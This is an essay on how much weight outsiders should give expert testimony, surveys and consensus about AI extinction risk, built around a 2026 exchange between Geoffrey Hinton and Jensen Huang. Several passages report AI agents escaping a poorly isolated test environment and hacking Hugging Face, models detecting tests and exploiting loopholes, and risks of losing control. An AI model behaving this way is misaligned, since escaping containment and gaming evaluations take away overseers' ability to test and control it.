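# Expert authority and contested claims about AI risk: how much one expert, a survey or a consensus should count

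## The question and the terms it turns on

Scientists, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. In this report, an AI risk claim is any claim that it could or could not do so. Few people can check the technical reasoning behind such a claim, so public arguments about it tend to become arguments about whether to believe a famous researcher, a survey of the field, or a supposed consensus among its members. How much weight to give each of these is an old problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what justifies a belief. The problem is harder than usual for AI because well-informed people contradict one another and some of them have a lot of money at stake.

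### The exchange between Hinton and Huang

Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang had this argument in public in September and October 2026. Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies need to build their most advanced models.

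The technology reporter Dina (2026) writes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told an American broadcaster in mid-September that there was zero chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Hinton replied on the Indian channel NDTV that people like Huang have "a large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI", since Huang wants to sell more chips. On 23 September the *New York Times* released a long conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein put Hinton's estimate to Huang. Scribner (2026) quotes Huang's answer in *Enough predictions*: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton said in the *Guardian* on 13 October that he had not been predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk.

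Huang and Hinton each both rely on authority and reject it, although here Huang sounds like a man who rejects it and Hinton like one who relies on it. Hinton does use his standing. In iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, a Greek report on the *Guardian* interview, he tells the makers of a documentary that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to put it at risk. Interviewers also treat him as an authority. The presenter in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) told her listeners that a warning from someone so central to the field gets one's attention. Yet in the same programme Hinton recalled that when he started out, most people in AI and computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that they were wrong. An outsider who followed the majority of experts then would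 have dismissed Hinton.

Huang dismisses the scientist's authority but then relies on his own. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification (checking that a design works) and 20 percent into the design itself, while most AI labs put 80 percent into making their models more capable. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports him saying that he expects the labs' balance to reverse. The comparison is persuasive mainly because Huang heads a company with a long record of shipping complicated hardware. His estimate of zero is also a claim about AI risk, and it needs evidence as much as Hinton's 10 percent does.

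Each side also accuses the other of ulterior motives. Scribner notes that Huang has suggested some of the talk of doom is meant to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Other critics say that the big AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep smaller competitors out.

### Four kinds of claim

Much of the confusion comes from treating "AI could kill us all" as one claim when people use it to mean four different ones. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* contains all four within about a page.

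One kind of claim about AI risk is about mechanism, meaning that a certain chain of events is technically possible. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and they may choose dangerous ways to reach the goals people set for them. A sufficiently capable agent might break into computer systems, cut off water and power, or help to build a biological weapon. Someone can accept that this is possible and still think it will never happen.

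An AI researcher's training bears most directly on claims of this kind, and on these Hinton and Huang agree more than they seem to. Both take seriously the events of July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *黄仁勋最新访谈*, by the Chinese writer 冷眸 (2026), gives Huang's explanation in detail. He describes an agent as software with an objective. If its developers specify the objective incompletely, the agent will take the most direct route to it, and in this case the developers had also failed to isolate the system properly. Safety researchers describe the fault in much the same way, but Huang disagrees that it involves anything mysterious that engineers cannot fix.

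A full account of how AI could cause extinction includes steps that no computer scientist studies. Whether a model can design a virus that spreads is partly a question for virologists. The Los Angeles Times describes optimists who argue that any AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the worst attempts easy to stop. That is also a claim about mechanism, and someone who runs a power grid may judge it better than someone who trains language models.

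A claim about timing adds a date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers know how fast their systems have improved and which obstacles they are working on, so their training helps here, up to a point. The date also depends on investment, electricity, the supply of chips and whether governments step in. (Coxon's sentence is, strictly, a report of what his colleagues believe. On that he was very well placed.)

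Other claims are about probability. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A probability means little without the event and the period it covers, and people often change both when they repeat it. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "this decade", which cuts ten years to three or four. Scribner reports Hinton's figure as the chance of societal collapse, NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports it as the chance of catastrophic harm, and Constantin reports it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. On almost any view, a collapse that most people survive is much more likely than extinction.

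The period matters just as much in comparing Hinton's number with Huang's, because Huang's zero covered only the years to 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is the same in each of the next thirty years and totals 10 percent. The risk before 2030 is then a little over 1 percent, or about 2.4 percent if the total is 20 percent. Hinton may well think the risk is concentrated in the early years, but much of the gap between "10 to 20 percent" and "zero" could come from the two men answering different questions.

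A researcher's training informs only the technical inputs to a probability like this. The rest is a judgment about how companies, armies and legislatures will behave over many years. Hinton told NDTV that his figure was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

The last kind of claim is about policy. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times, "We need to stop AI now." Getting from a probability to that conclusion also requires judgments about what would be lost by stopping, who would bear the loss, what other countries would do and how much risk is acceptable. AI researchers can say whether a proposed safeguard would work, but on these other questions their opinions count no more than any other citizen's.

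People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree about policy. Huang told Klein that if labs really have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and he supported outside safety auditors. In a letter in October, Hinton and some 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Someone could sign that letter whether they put the probability at 1 percent or 50 percent.

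### Testimony, deference and consensus

Testimony is someone's statement, taken as evidence that what they state is true. It differs from an argument, which a listener can examine without caring who made it. When Hinton explained on WBUR that a neural network learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between simulated neurons, his audience could follow and check the explanation. When he gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, they have little besides his word. Huang's figure of zero is likewise testimony, while his account of what went wrong with the agents is an argument.

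Deference goes further than giving an expert's testimony some weight. It means adopting the expert's belief because the expert holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. People rightly defer to pharmacists about which drugs are dangerous together. If a listener who thought the chance of catastrophe was 2 percent moves to 5 after hearing Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, she has treated his opinion as evidence. She would be deferring if she adopted his estimate as her own.

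Whom to defer to, if anyone, depends on who is a relevant expert, meaning someone whose training and experience make them more reliable than others on the exact claim in dispute. Michael Burry, an investor famous for his market bets, has dismissed the doomsday theories about AI and, NDTV reports, offered two explanations for them. Either progress has slowed and AI executives want an excuse, or they are talking up the power of their products to raise their valuations before going public. Burry is a relevant expert on how companies behave before a share sale, but he can't judge from that experience whether an AI system could escape human control.

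The lab employees whom Klein cited to Huang are a similar case. More than 1,300 of them had signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They work inside those companies, so few outsiders know more about that pressure, but their signatures are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

A letter like theirs also doesn't establish an expert consensus, which is agreement among nearly all the relevant experts. The signatures show how many people agreed, but not how many declined or never saw the letter. A majority is not enough for a consensus either, and an average doesn't show whether one exists. If nineteen researchers put the chance of catastrophe at zero and one puts it at 100 percent, the average is 5 percent, though none of them believes that figure. The average is also 5 percent if all twenty agree on that number.

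### When an appeal to authority is a fallacy

An appeal to authority is a fallacy in two situations, though people often use the label to dismiss experts whose conclusions they dislike. The first is when a speaker treats an expert's word as proof, as in "Hinton believes it, so it is true." Even eminent experts make mistakes, so the conclusion does not follow. The second is when the expert's authority comes from a different field. A Nobel Prize in Physics for work on superconductors, for example, would be a poor reason to trust someone about AI. Hinton's prize was for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible, so it is relevant to claims about how such systems work, but it does not show that he can forecast what governments and companies will do with them.

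Outside those two situations, an expert's opinion is ordinary evidence, of the kind courts and hospitals use every day. Huang's remark about scientists is a good answer to someone who offers Hinton's word as proof, but it doesn't answer the more modest claim that Hinton's opinion should count for something. Hinton's remark about chip sales has a similar limit. A financial interest is a reason to give Huang's testimony less weight, but it doesn't make his arguments about containment and testing any better or worse.

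A statement can therefore be a good reason to change one's confidence without settling the question. It settles the question only if it brings confidence so close to 0 or 100 percent that further opinions hardly matter. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For example, the listener who starts at 2 percent has odds of 1 to 49. Suppose a scientist like Hinton is three times as likely to warn of a catastrophe if one is coming as if one is not (an invented figure). Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 49, or about 6 percent. The warning has nearly tripled the listener's estimate, but the listener still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely.

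The same calculation shows how a conflict of interest affects the weight of a claim. If the head of a chip company would call AI safe whether or not it was, his reassurance has a likelihood ratio near 1, and the listener's estimate should stay at about 2 percent. It is a mistake to treat an interested party's defence of a product as a sign that the product is unsafe, as people often do, unless he would have kept quiet about a safe one.

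It also shows why a literal zero is an odd thing to claim. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held that probability. Huang presumably means that the chance is too small to worry about, a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

Claims about mechanism can sometimes escape the need for testimony altogether, because somebody observes the thing happening. Hinton told the *Guardian* that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other, and that it has now happened. Nobody needs an expert's word for that any longer. No comparable observation is available for the probability of extinction, and so the disagreement over whose word to take persists. There are, broadly, five views on it:

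- Outsiders should follow the balance of opinion among the relevant experts, because they have no better way to weigh the technical reasons.
- One expert who is unusually well placed can rightly move an outsider a long way, even when colleagues disagree.
- What deserves judgment is the argument, and the fame or number of the people who make it is at most a reason to listen.
- Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting an event of this kind, so neither the alarmed nor the reassuring can claim an expert's authority on it.
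- A credible warning of irreversible harm is enough to justify precautions, whether or not the experts agree on how likely the harm is.

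## The view that outsiders should follow the balance of expert opinion

Someone who has never trained a neural network has to get most of her beliefs about neural networks from people who have. Philosophers who defend deference argue that this is rational, and that trying to avoid it usually makes a person's beliefs worse. On their view, an outsider assessing a claim about AI risk should find out what the relevant experts think, believe them if they agree, and suspend judgment if they are divided.

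### Relying on evidence that someone else has

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these, but he does not have time to look into them all. He might never be able to check others, such as the theory of relativity, because he lacks the mathematics. Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If one person has good reasons to think that another has good reasons for a belief, she can rationally adopt it, even if she could not follow those reasons herself.

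In Hardwig's view, an outsider may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether they are any good. If the experts reject an objection, the outsider may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. Suppose she thinks worries about losing control of AI are silly because people could always pull the plug. If the researchers who study the problem all tell her that wouldn't work, Hardwig would have her drop the objection, whether or not she understands why.

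Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and many could not have explained how a given number in the report was obtained. Similarly, an engineer who trains a model at an AI company may know what it can do in biology only because a colleague has tested it.

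Hardwig requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind the claim that smoking causes cancer ends in studies of smokers, and the chain behind the claim that AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 ends in records of what the agents did. But if someone believes in a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe because Hinton does, the chain ends in what Hinton called a gut feeling.

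Hardwig also says an outsider may refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. That makes AI an awkward case, since many of the best-informed people work for companies that sell it.

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, makes a similar case based on accuracy. If you could use only one of two measuring devices, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, you would use the more accurate one. Huemer sees no reason to choose differently when the worse device is your own judgment. He considers a person who can accept what most experts believe, give up on the question, or assess the arguments herself. If the experts have reached a consensus and she assesses the arguments,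 she may agree with them and gain nothing, disagree and probably be mistaken, or end up undecided and miss a belief that was probably true.

If the experts have no consensus, Huemer recommends suspending judgment. Experts who have spent years on the question still disagree, which suggests that a typical expert is not reliable about it, and an outsider has no reason to think she would do better.

Huemer argues against weighing one's own assessment together with the experts' opinions, though this may seem more sensible than deferring to them entirely. An outsider's impression deserves less weight than a single expert's, so it would hardly count once she had consulted many of them, and she would be tempted to give it far too much. He also notes that professors tell students to think for themselves, yet no professor would believe an undergraduate's conclusion about the nature of morality just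 because the student said he had thought hard about it. If the student's reasoning isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust, it is unclear why the student should trust it.

The argument is good wherever experts really are more reliable than outsiders. Huemer builds this in by defining experts as intelligent, well-informed people who have studied the issue at length. That description fits AI researchers on claims about mechanism, such as whether a given safeguard would stop an agent from copying itself to another computer. But nobody knows whether their accuracy on the probability of human extinction is closer to 80 percent or to a coin toss. Huemer makes an exception for biased experts, but he requires more than the mere possibility of bias. An outsider who dismisses AI researchers because the industry pays them also needs some evidence that people like her are less biased.

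### Whether an expert's belief should replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Huemer. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them, as Baril explains in her review of the book. Philosophers call this pre-emption. On this view, if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket.

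The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) sets it out before arguing against it. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some subject, and I judge each case myself but then give the authority's answer some extra weight. When the extra weight changes my answer to the authority's, I make mistakes as rarely as the authority does, but when I still disagree, I make them as often as before. So I would do best by always adopting the authority's answer. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 percent of the time, while people bet on green only about three times in four and are right about 62 percent of the time.

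Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves no defence against a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has plenty of evidence against this, but under pre-emption she may not use it. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous statement can make a person withdraw her trust. If a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient would stop trusting him about her health. Lackey replies that the prescription looks outrageous only because of what the patient already knows about pills, so the patient must be weighing that knowledge. Members of a cult may never notice anything outrageous, because everyone around them believes the same things.

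Lackey also thinks Raz's argument proves less than he wanted. People who follow an authority except when they know it is wrong will do better than people who always follow it, but to know when it is wrong, they have to keep weighing their own evidence. She would therefore treat experts as advisers, like expert witnesses at a trial, where the jury hears both sides and decides.

In reply, Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, narrows the principle. An expert's judgment should replace only those of the outsider's reasons that fall within the expert's field and that the expert has presumably already taken into account, since using them again would count them twice. The patient may still use evidence from outside medicine, above all what she knows about other doctors. She has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, so her doctor is evidently alone in his opinion, and that is reason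 enough to reject it.

Grundmann also warns against trusting the feeling that a claim is absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show that the prize isn't behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. About 85 percent of people stay put, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Experts who recommend switching are right, even though they sound wrong to most listeners. Hinton describes the same habit when he complains that people once dismissed rogue agents as science fiction.

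Grundmann concedes, however, that a patient who is cut off from every other doctor would have no grounds for refusing the pills. Lackey has since pressed the point in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, which criticizes revised versions of pre-emption as well as the original. Few people are as isolated as that patient, but someone who hears about AI from only one company or online community is in a milder version of the same position, and should find out what the rest of the field thinks before deferring to anyone.

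For AI risk, I would not put much weight on pre-emption.

Hinton and Huang contradict each other. Lackey points out that a person who lets authorities replace her own reasons cannot choose between two who disagree, because she would have to weigh one against the other. Grundmann proposes looking at how many other experts take each side. This makes the field as a whole the authority, and it requires a reason to think that majorities are reliable.

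### Why a majority can be more accurate than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave such a reason in 1785. If 101 judges each decide a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The chance of that is the sum of the chances of exactly 51 correct votes, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. The chance of exactly *k* correct votes is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 101. The total is about 98 percent. The majority is more reliable than any single judge because the judges' independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

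Condorcet's theorem also has a less comforting half. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority worse:

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time | 51% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |

The result depends on several assumptions, and the contested AI risk claims strain all of them:

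- The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. "Will AI cause human extinction this century?" qualifies, but most experts offer a probability, and a majority vote cannot check one of those.
- Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody has a record of judging human extinctions, so this is a guess.
- The judges make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and often trained under the same people. If the 101 judges belonged to three schools of similar size whose members always voted alike, the majority would be right only 65 percent of the time.
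- The judges vote for what they believe. An employee with shares in an AI company might not.

The 98 percent is also the chance of a correct majority before the votes are counted. Once they are counted, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. With judges who are right 60 percent of the time, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A vote of 60 to 41 has a likelihood ratio of about 2,200, which would settle most questions. A vote of 52 to 49 has a ratio of only 3.4, so a narrow majority of a large field can be hardly stronger evidence than a single warning from a scientist like Hinton, for which the invented figure was 3.

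### When a consensus is a sign of knowledge

A large majority of experts can still mislead outsiders if they agree for reasons other than the truth of the claim. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues that no single method guarantees scientists' results, but that scientists deserve trust because a claim has normally survived criticism from many people by the time they accept it. This criticism works best when the critics differ in background and outlook. One of her examples is the American physician Edward Clarke, who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's reproductive health by using up their limited energy. Many doctors found this plausible, but Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women in the profession, collected evidence against it. A profession with more members like her would have been less likely to take Clarke seriously.

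The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that an outsider should ask whether knowledge is the best explanation of researchers' agreement, since researchers may also agree because they share a bias or face a common enemy. Miller thinks knowledge is probably the best explanation if three conditions hold. Several different lines of evidence have to support the same conclusion. The researchers have to share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. And the agreement has to include people with different interests and backgrounds, such as researchers from both industry and universities, or people with different politics.

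Finnur Dellsén, another philosopher, adds in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a few dissenters can make the majority view more credible, because unanimity raises the suspicion that people are following one another. Suppose an outsider thinks twenty experts are equally likely to judge independently or to all repeat one leading figure. Suppose also that anyone who does judge, including the leading figure, is right 80 percent of the time. If all twenty agree, they are probably copying, and their agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by only about 4. If they split 17 to 3, they cannot all be copying, and the odds that the majority is right rise by a factor of more than 200 million. A ten-to-ten split favors neither side. These numbers are invented, and no real field is so simple.

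In an earlier paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), Dellsén argued that experts who disagree on some questions are more believable on the questions where they agree. This is probably the most useful idea in the literature for assessing claims about AI. Nobody who has followed the argument between Hinton and Huang would suspect them of coordinating, so the claims they both accept deserve attention.

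### What AI experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official account of expert opinion on AI. It grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, chairs the project. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The listed countries include China and India but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft. The senior advisers include Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about catastrophic predictions.

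That looks like the social diversity Miller asks for, but the contributors did not endorse the report's conclusions. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text is a synthesis of research and does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. The report also makes no policy recommendations. Citing it as proof that 100 experts hold a particular opinion misuses it.

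Bengio and colleagues make their firmest claims about what people have already observed. They write that AI systems have kept improving, especially in mathematics and programming, while still failing at some seemingly easy tasks. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Testing models before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

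The International AI Safety Report is much less definite about the future. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or stall, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. Almost any expert could accept that sentence, because it excludes almost nothing. The first edition, from January 2025, openly reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

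Miller's conditions help to sort these claims. The best candidate for knowledge is the claim that an AI agent can pursue its goal in harmful ways its developers did not intend, and can escape a poorly isolated test environment. The evidence comes from deliberate tests and real incidents, and it fits safety researchers' earlier theoretical arguments. Huang accepts the claim despite his commercial interest. The claim that pre-release tests can miss dangerous capabilities is nearly as well supported. So is the claim that AI has improved quickly and unevenly, for which companies and their critics can examine the same results.

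The question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction meets none of the conditions for following expert opinion. The evidence for any particular figure consists mostly of arguments and extrapolation, and experts disagree about which of these deserve any weight. Their figures also refer to different events and periods. In surveys, AI researchers' answers vary very widely. Experts have no consensus on when a catastrophe might happen, or on whether companies should stop developing more powerful systems. They agree on little more in policy than containment and outside checks, which Hinton and Huang both support in some form.

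Where experts are this divided, Hardwig and Huemer would both tell an outsider to suspend judgment. This rules out confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. Someone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about because the experts disagree has sided with the optimists. An outsider who follows the advice would regard a catastrophe as an open possibility and would not claim that the experts back any particular estimate of its probability.

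Voters and legislators still have to decide something in the meantime. Hardwig admits that a person who cannot suspend belief will have to decide on a basis that isn't rational, which is little help to a legislator who must vote on a bill. She can at least act on the claims that experts broadly agree on. If agents sometimes escape and tests sometimes miss what a model can do, then better isolation and independent testing make sense even to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. Whether to halt the work altogether depends much more on the probability of extinction, and the balance of expert opinion doesn't guide her on that.

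## The view that one well-placed expert can carry great weight

Counting opinions gives every expert the same weight, although some have seen things the rest have not. If a hundred engineers say a bridge is safe, but the one who climbed under it last week says a beam has cracked, a sensible driver takes another road. On this view, an outsider assessing AI risk should look for the expert who is best placed to know and move a long way toward that expert's opinion, even if most of the expert's colleagues disagree, provided she has good grounds for thinking the expert better placed than they are.

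On this view, one expert's opinion can deserve great weight for any of four reasons. The expert may have private information. They may lose something by speaking, or speak against their own interest. They may know the specific question better than the average member of their field. Or they may have changed their mind, which suggests that they saw evidence strong enough to persuade them.

### The arithmetic of a single opinion

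Suppose an outsider gives a 5 percent chance to the claim that people will permanently lose control of an AI system within twenty years. An expert then asserts the claim. She thinks an expert like him would assert it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Out of 1,000 claims to which she gives the same 5 percent chance, about 50 would be true and 950 false. He would assert about 30 of the true ones and 190 of the false ones, so about 30 of his 220 assertions would be true. Her estimate should therefore rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

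The likelihood ratio here is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The four grounds are all reasons to think that the two probabilities lie further apart than usual. Other kinds of speaker have other ratios, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Who asserts the claim | Chance of asserting it if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 5 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert above | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 14% |
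| Someone with strong reasons to keep quiet | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 24% |
| Someone who has worried about it for years | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Someone who profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

The person with reasons to keep quiet is less likely to speak up even when the claim is true, but his warning carries the most weight because he would rarely give it if the claim were false. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgment is evidence at all. In the table's terms, he wants proof that the first two columns differ. That is reasonable to ask when nobody has been able to check the experts' answers on the subject.

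The calculation suits an expert who asserts a claim outright, but many of the people who warn about AI give a probability instead. In September 2026 Hinton said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. An outsider who started at 5 percent would normally end up between the two figures, not at 14 percent, which is higher than Hinton's own estimate.

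### What insiders know, and what it costs them to say it

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, looks at first like the bridge inspector. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and other insiders' replies. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Outsiders had no way of knowing that. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and was previously at Google DeepMind, replied that the sentiment was common among her peers. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, their colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

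None of the posts describes a secret result that would convince an outsider that these people are right to be afraid. Coxon conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). A former OpenAI employee who knew him there told the BBC, in a report relayed by the Albanian news site Mesazhi, that Coxon's fears seemed exaggerated, given how little detail and evidence he offered. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But in a passage in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading labs plausible, and that is the part Coxon was in a position to observe.

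Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon became famous for its estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, but another claim in it deserves more weight. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to have one. Hardly anyone is in a better position to know. The admission also reflects badly on his employer and on him, since finding such a plan is more or less his job. Suppose an outsider had thought it 50 percent likely that Anthropic had a plan, and that Hubinger would say there was no plan with probability 0.5 if there were none and 0.02 if there were one. The likelihood ratio is 25, so the outsider should now be about 96 percent sure that there is no plan.

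One expert can come close to settling a question of that kind. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction should carry less weight, because much of what it depends on lies outside his job. People who fear AI are also more likely than others to choose a career in alignment, so he would probably have given a high figure whether or not the danger was real. His estimate is therefore closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

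Coxon also gave up his job, and few people would do that for something they did not believe. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, is unimpressed. He said in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), that young people who resign know they will attract attention, get to feel virtuous, and already have their stock options. But NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, and if that is right, he gave up money. Drake Thomas, who is still at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of everyone surviving. He may well mean it, but writing it did not require him to give up any equity.

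Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He was 75 and already famous, so he risked much less than a researcher at the start of a career would. But the resignation removed one reason to doubt him, since Google no longer had any hold over what he said.

A resignation supports a claim only if the claim was the reason for it. Alex Turner, who backed Coxon's warning, had left Google DeepMind in June, and Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* connects his departure with "killer drones". Even a resignation that involves great personal sacrifice is stronger evidence that the person is sincere than that the claim is accurate. An outsider who never suspected the insiders of lying should therefore hardly change her mind about AI because of their sacrifices.

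An expert's change of mind can be better evidence than a sacrifice if it came from something he learned. Hinton's came from his own research. According to a comment on the forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he was trying to develop a learning method closer to the way brains work, and became worried when he realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was going to outperform any such method. This is a technical judgment in the field he knows best, and it gives an outsider some reason to think that machines could learn better than people do. His discovery has little bearing on whether such machines would harm anyone.

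Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a more modest statement a few hours before Coxon resigned. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and saying he wasn't sure. Because Clark's job is to advance AI and he could not have been following Coxon's lead, his doubt is more surprising than a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has worried about AI for many years. Christiano's warning was still partly new, however. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

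A count of experts who changed their minds should include changes in both directions, though. Some researchers who were worried in 2023 may have since stopped worrying, and reporters have less reason to look for them.

### Experts named in advance and experts found afterwards

A large field is likely to contain someone who would make an extreme claim whether or not it was true. Suppose one expert in a thousand would announce that AI is about to destroy humanity even if it wasn't. Each expert then has a 0.999 chance of not doing so. In a field of 3,000, the chance that nobody would is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. So there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one expert would make the claim even if it were false.

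If the claim is true, the chance of finding someone in the field who supports it is at most 100 percent. Since that chance is 95 percent even if the claim is false, finding such a person has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. This raises an outsider's probability that the claim is true from 5 percent to at most about 5.25 percent.

The warning would have counted for more if she had chosen one expert before anyone had spoken. Suppose each expert has a 3 in 1,000 chance of giving the warning if the claim is true, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is false. If the person she chose then gives it, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her estimate rises to 14 percent. She has learned what a particular person thinks, whereas from the same words by an expert she picked out afterward, she would have learned only that a field of 3,000 is not unanimous.

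Lotteries work the same way. Somebody wins the jackpot most months, so a win alone is no sign of cheating, but a win by the lottery director's brother would be if a suspicious neighbour had predicted it the week before.

Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon before he resigned. His thread reached tens of millions of people because of what it said. Researchers had already left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic earlier in 2026. At companies with thousands of employees, some employees will quit out of fear of what they are building, whether or not the fear is justified. This matters less for Coxon's report on what his colleagues believe, because several of them confirmed it.

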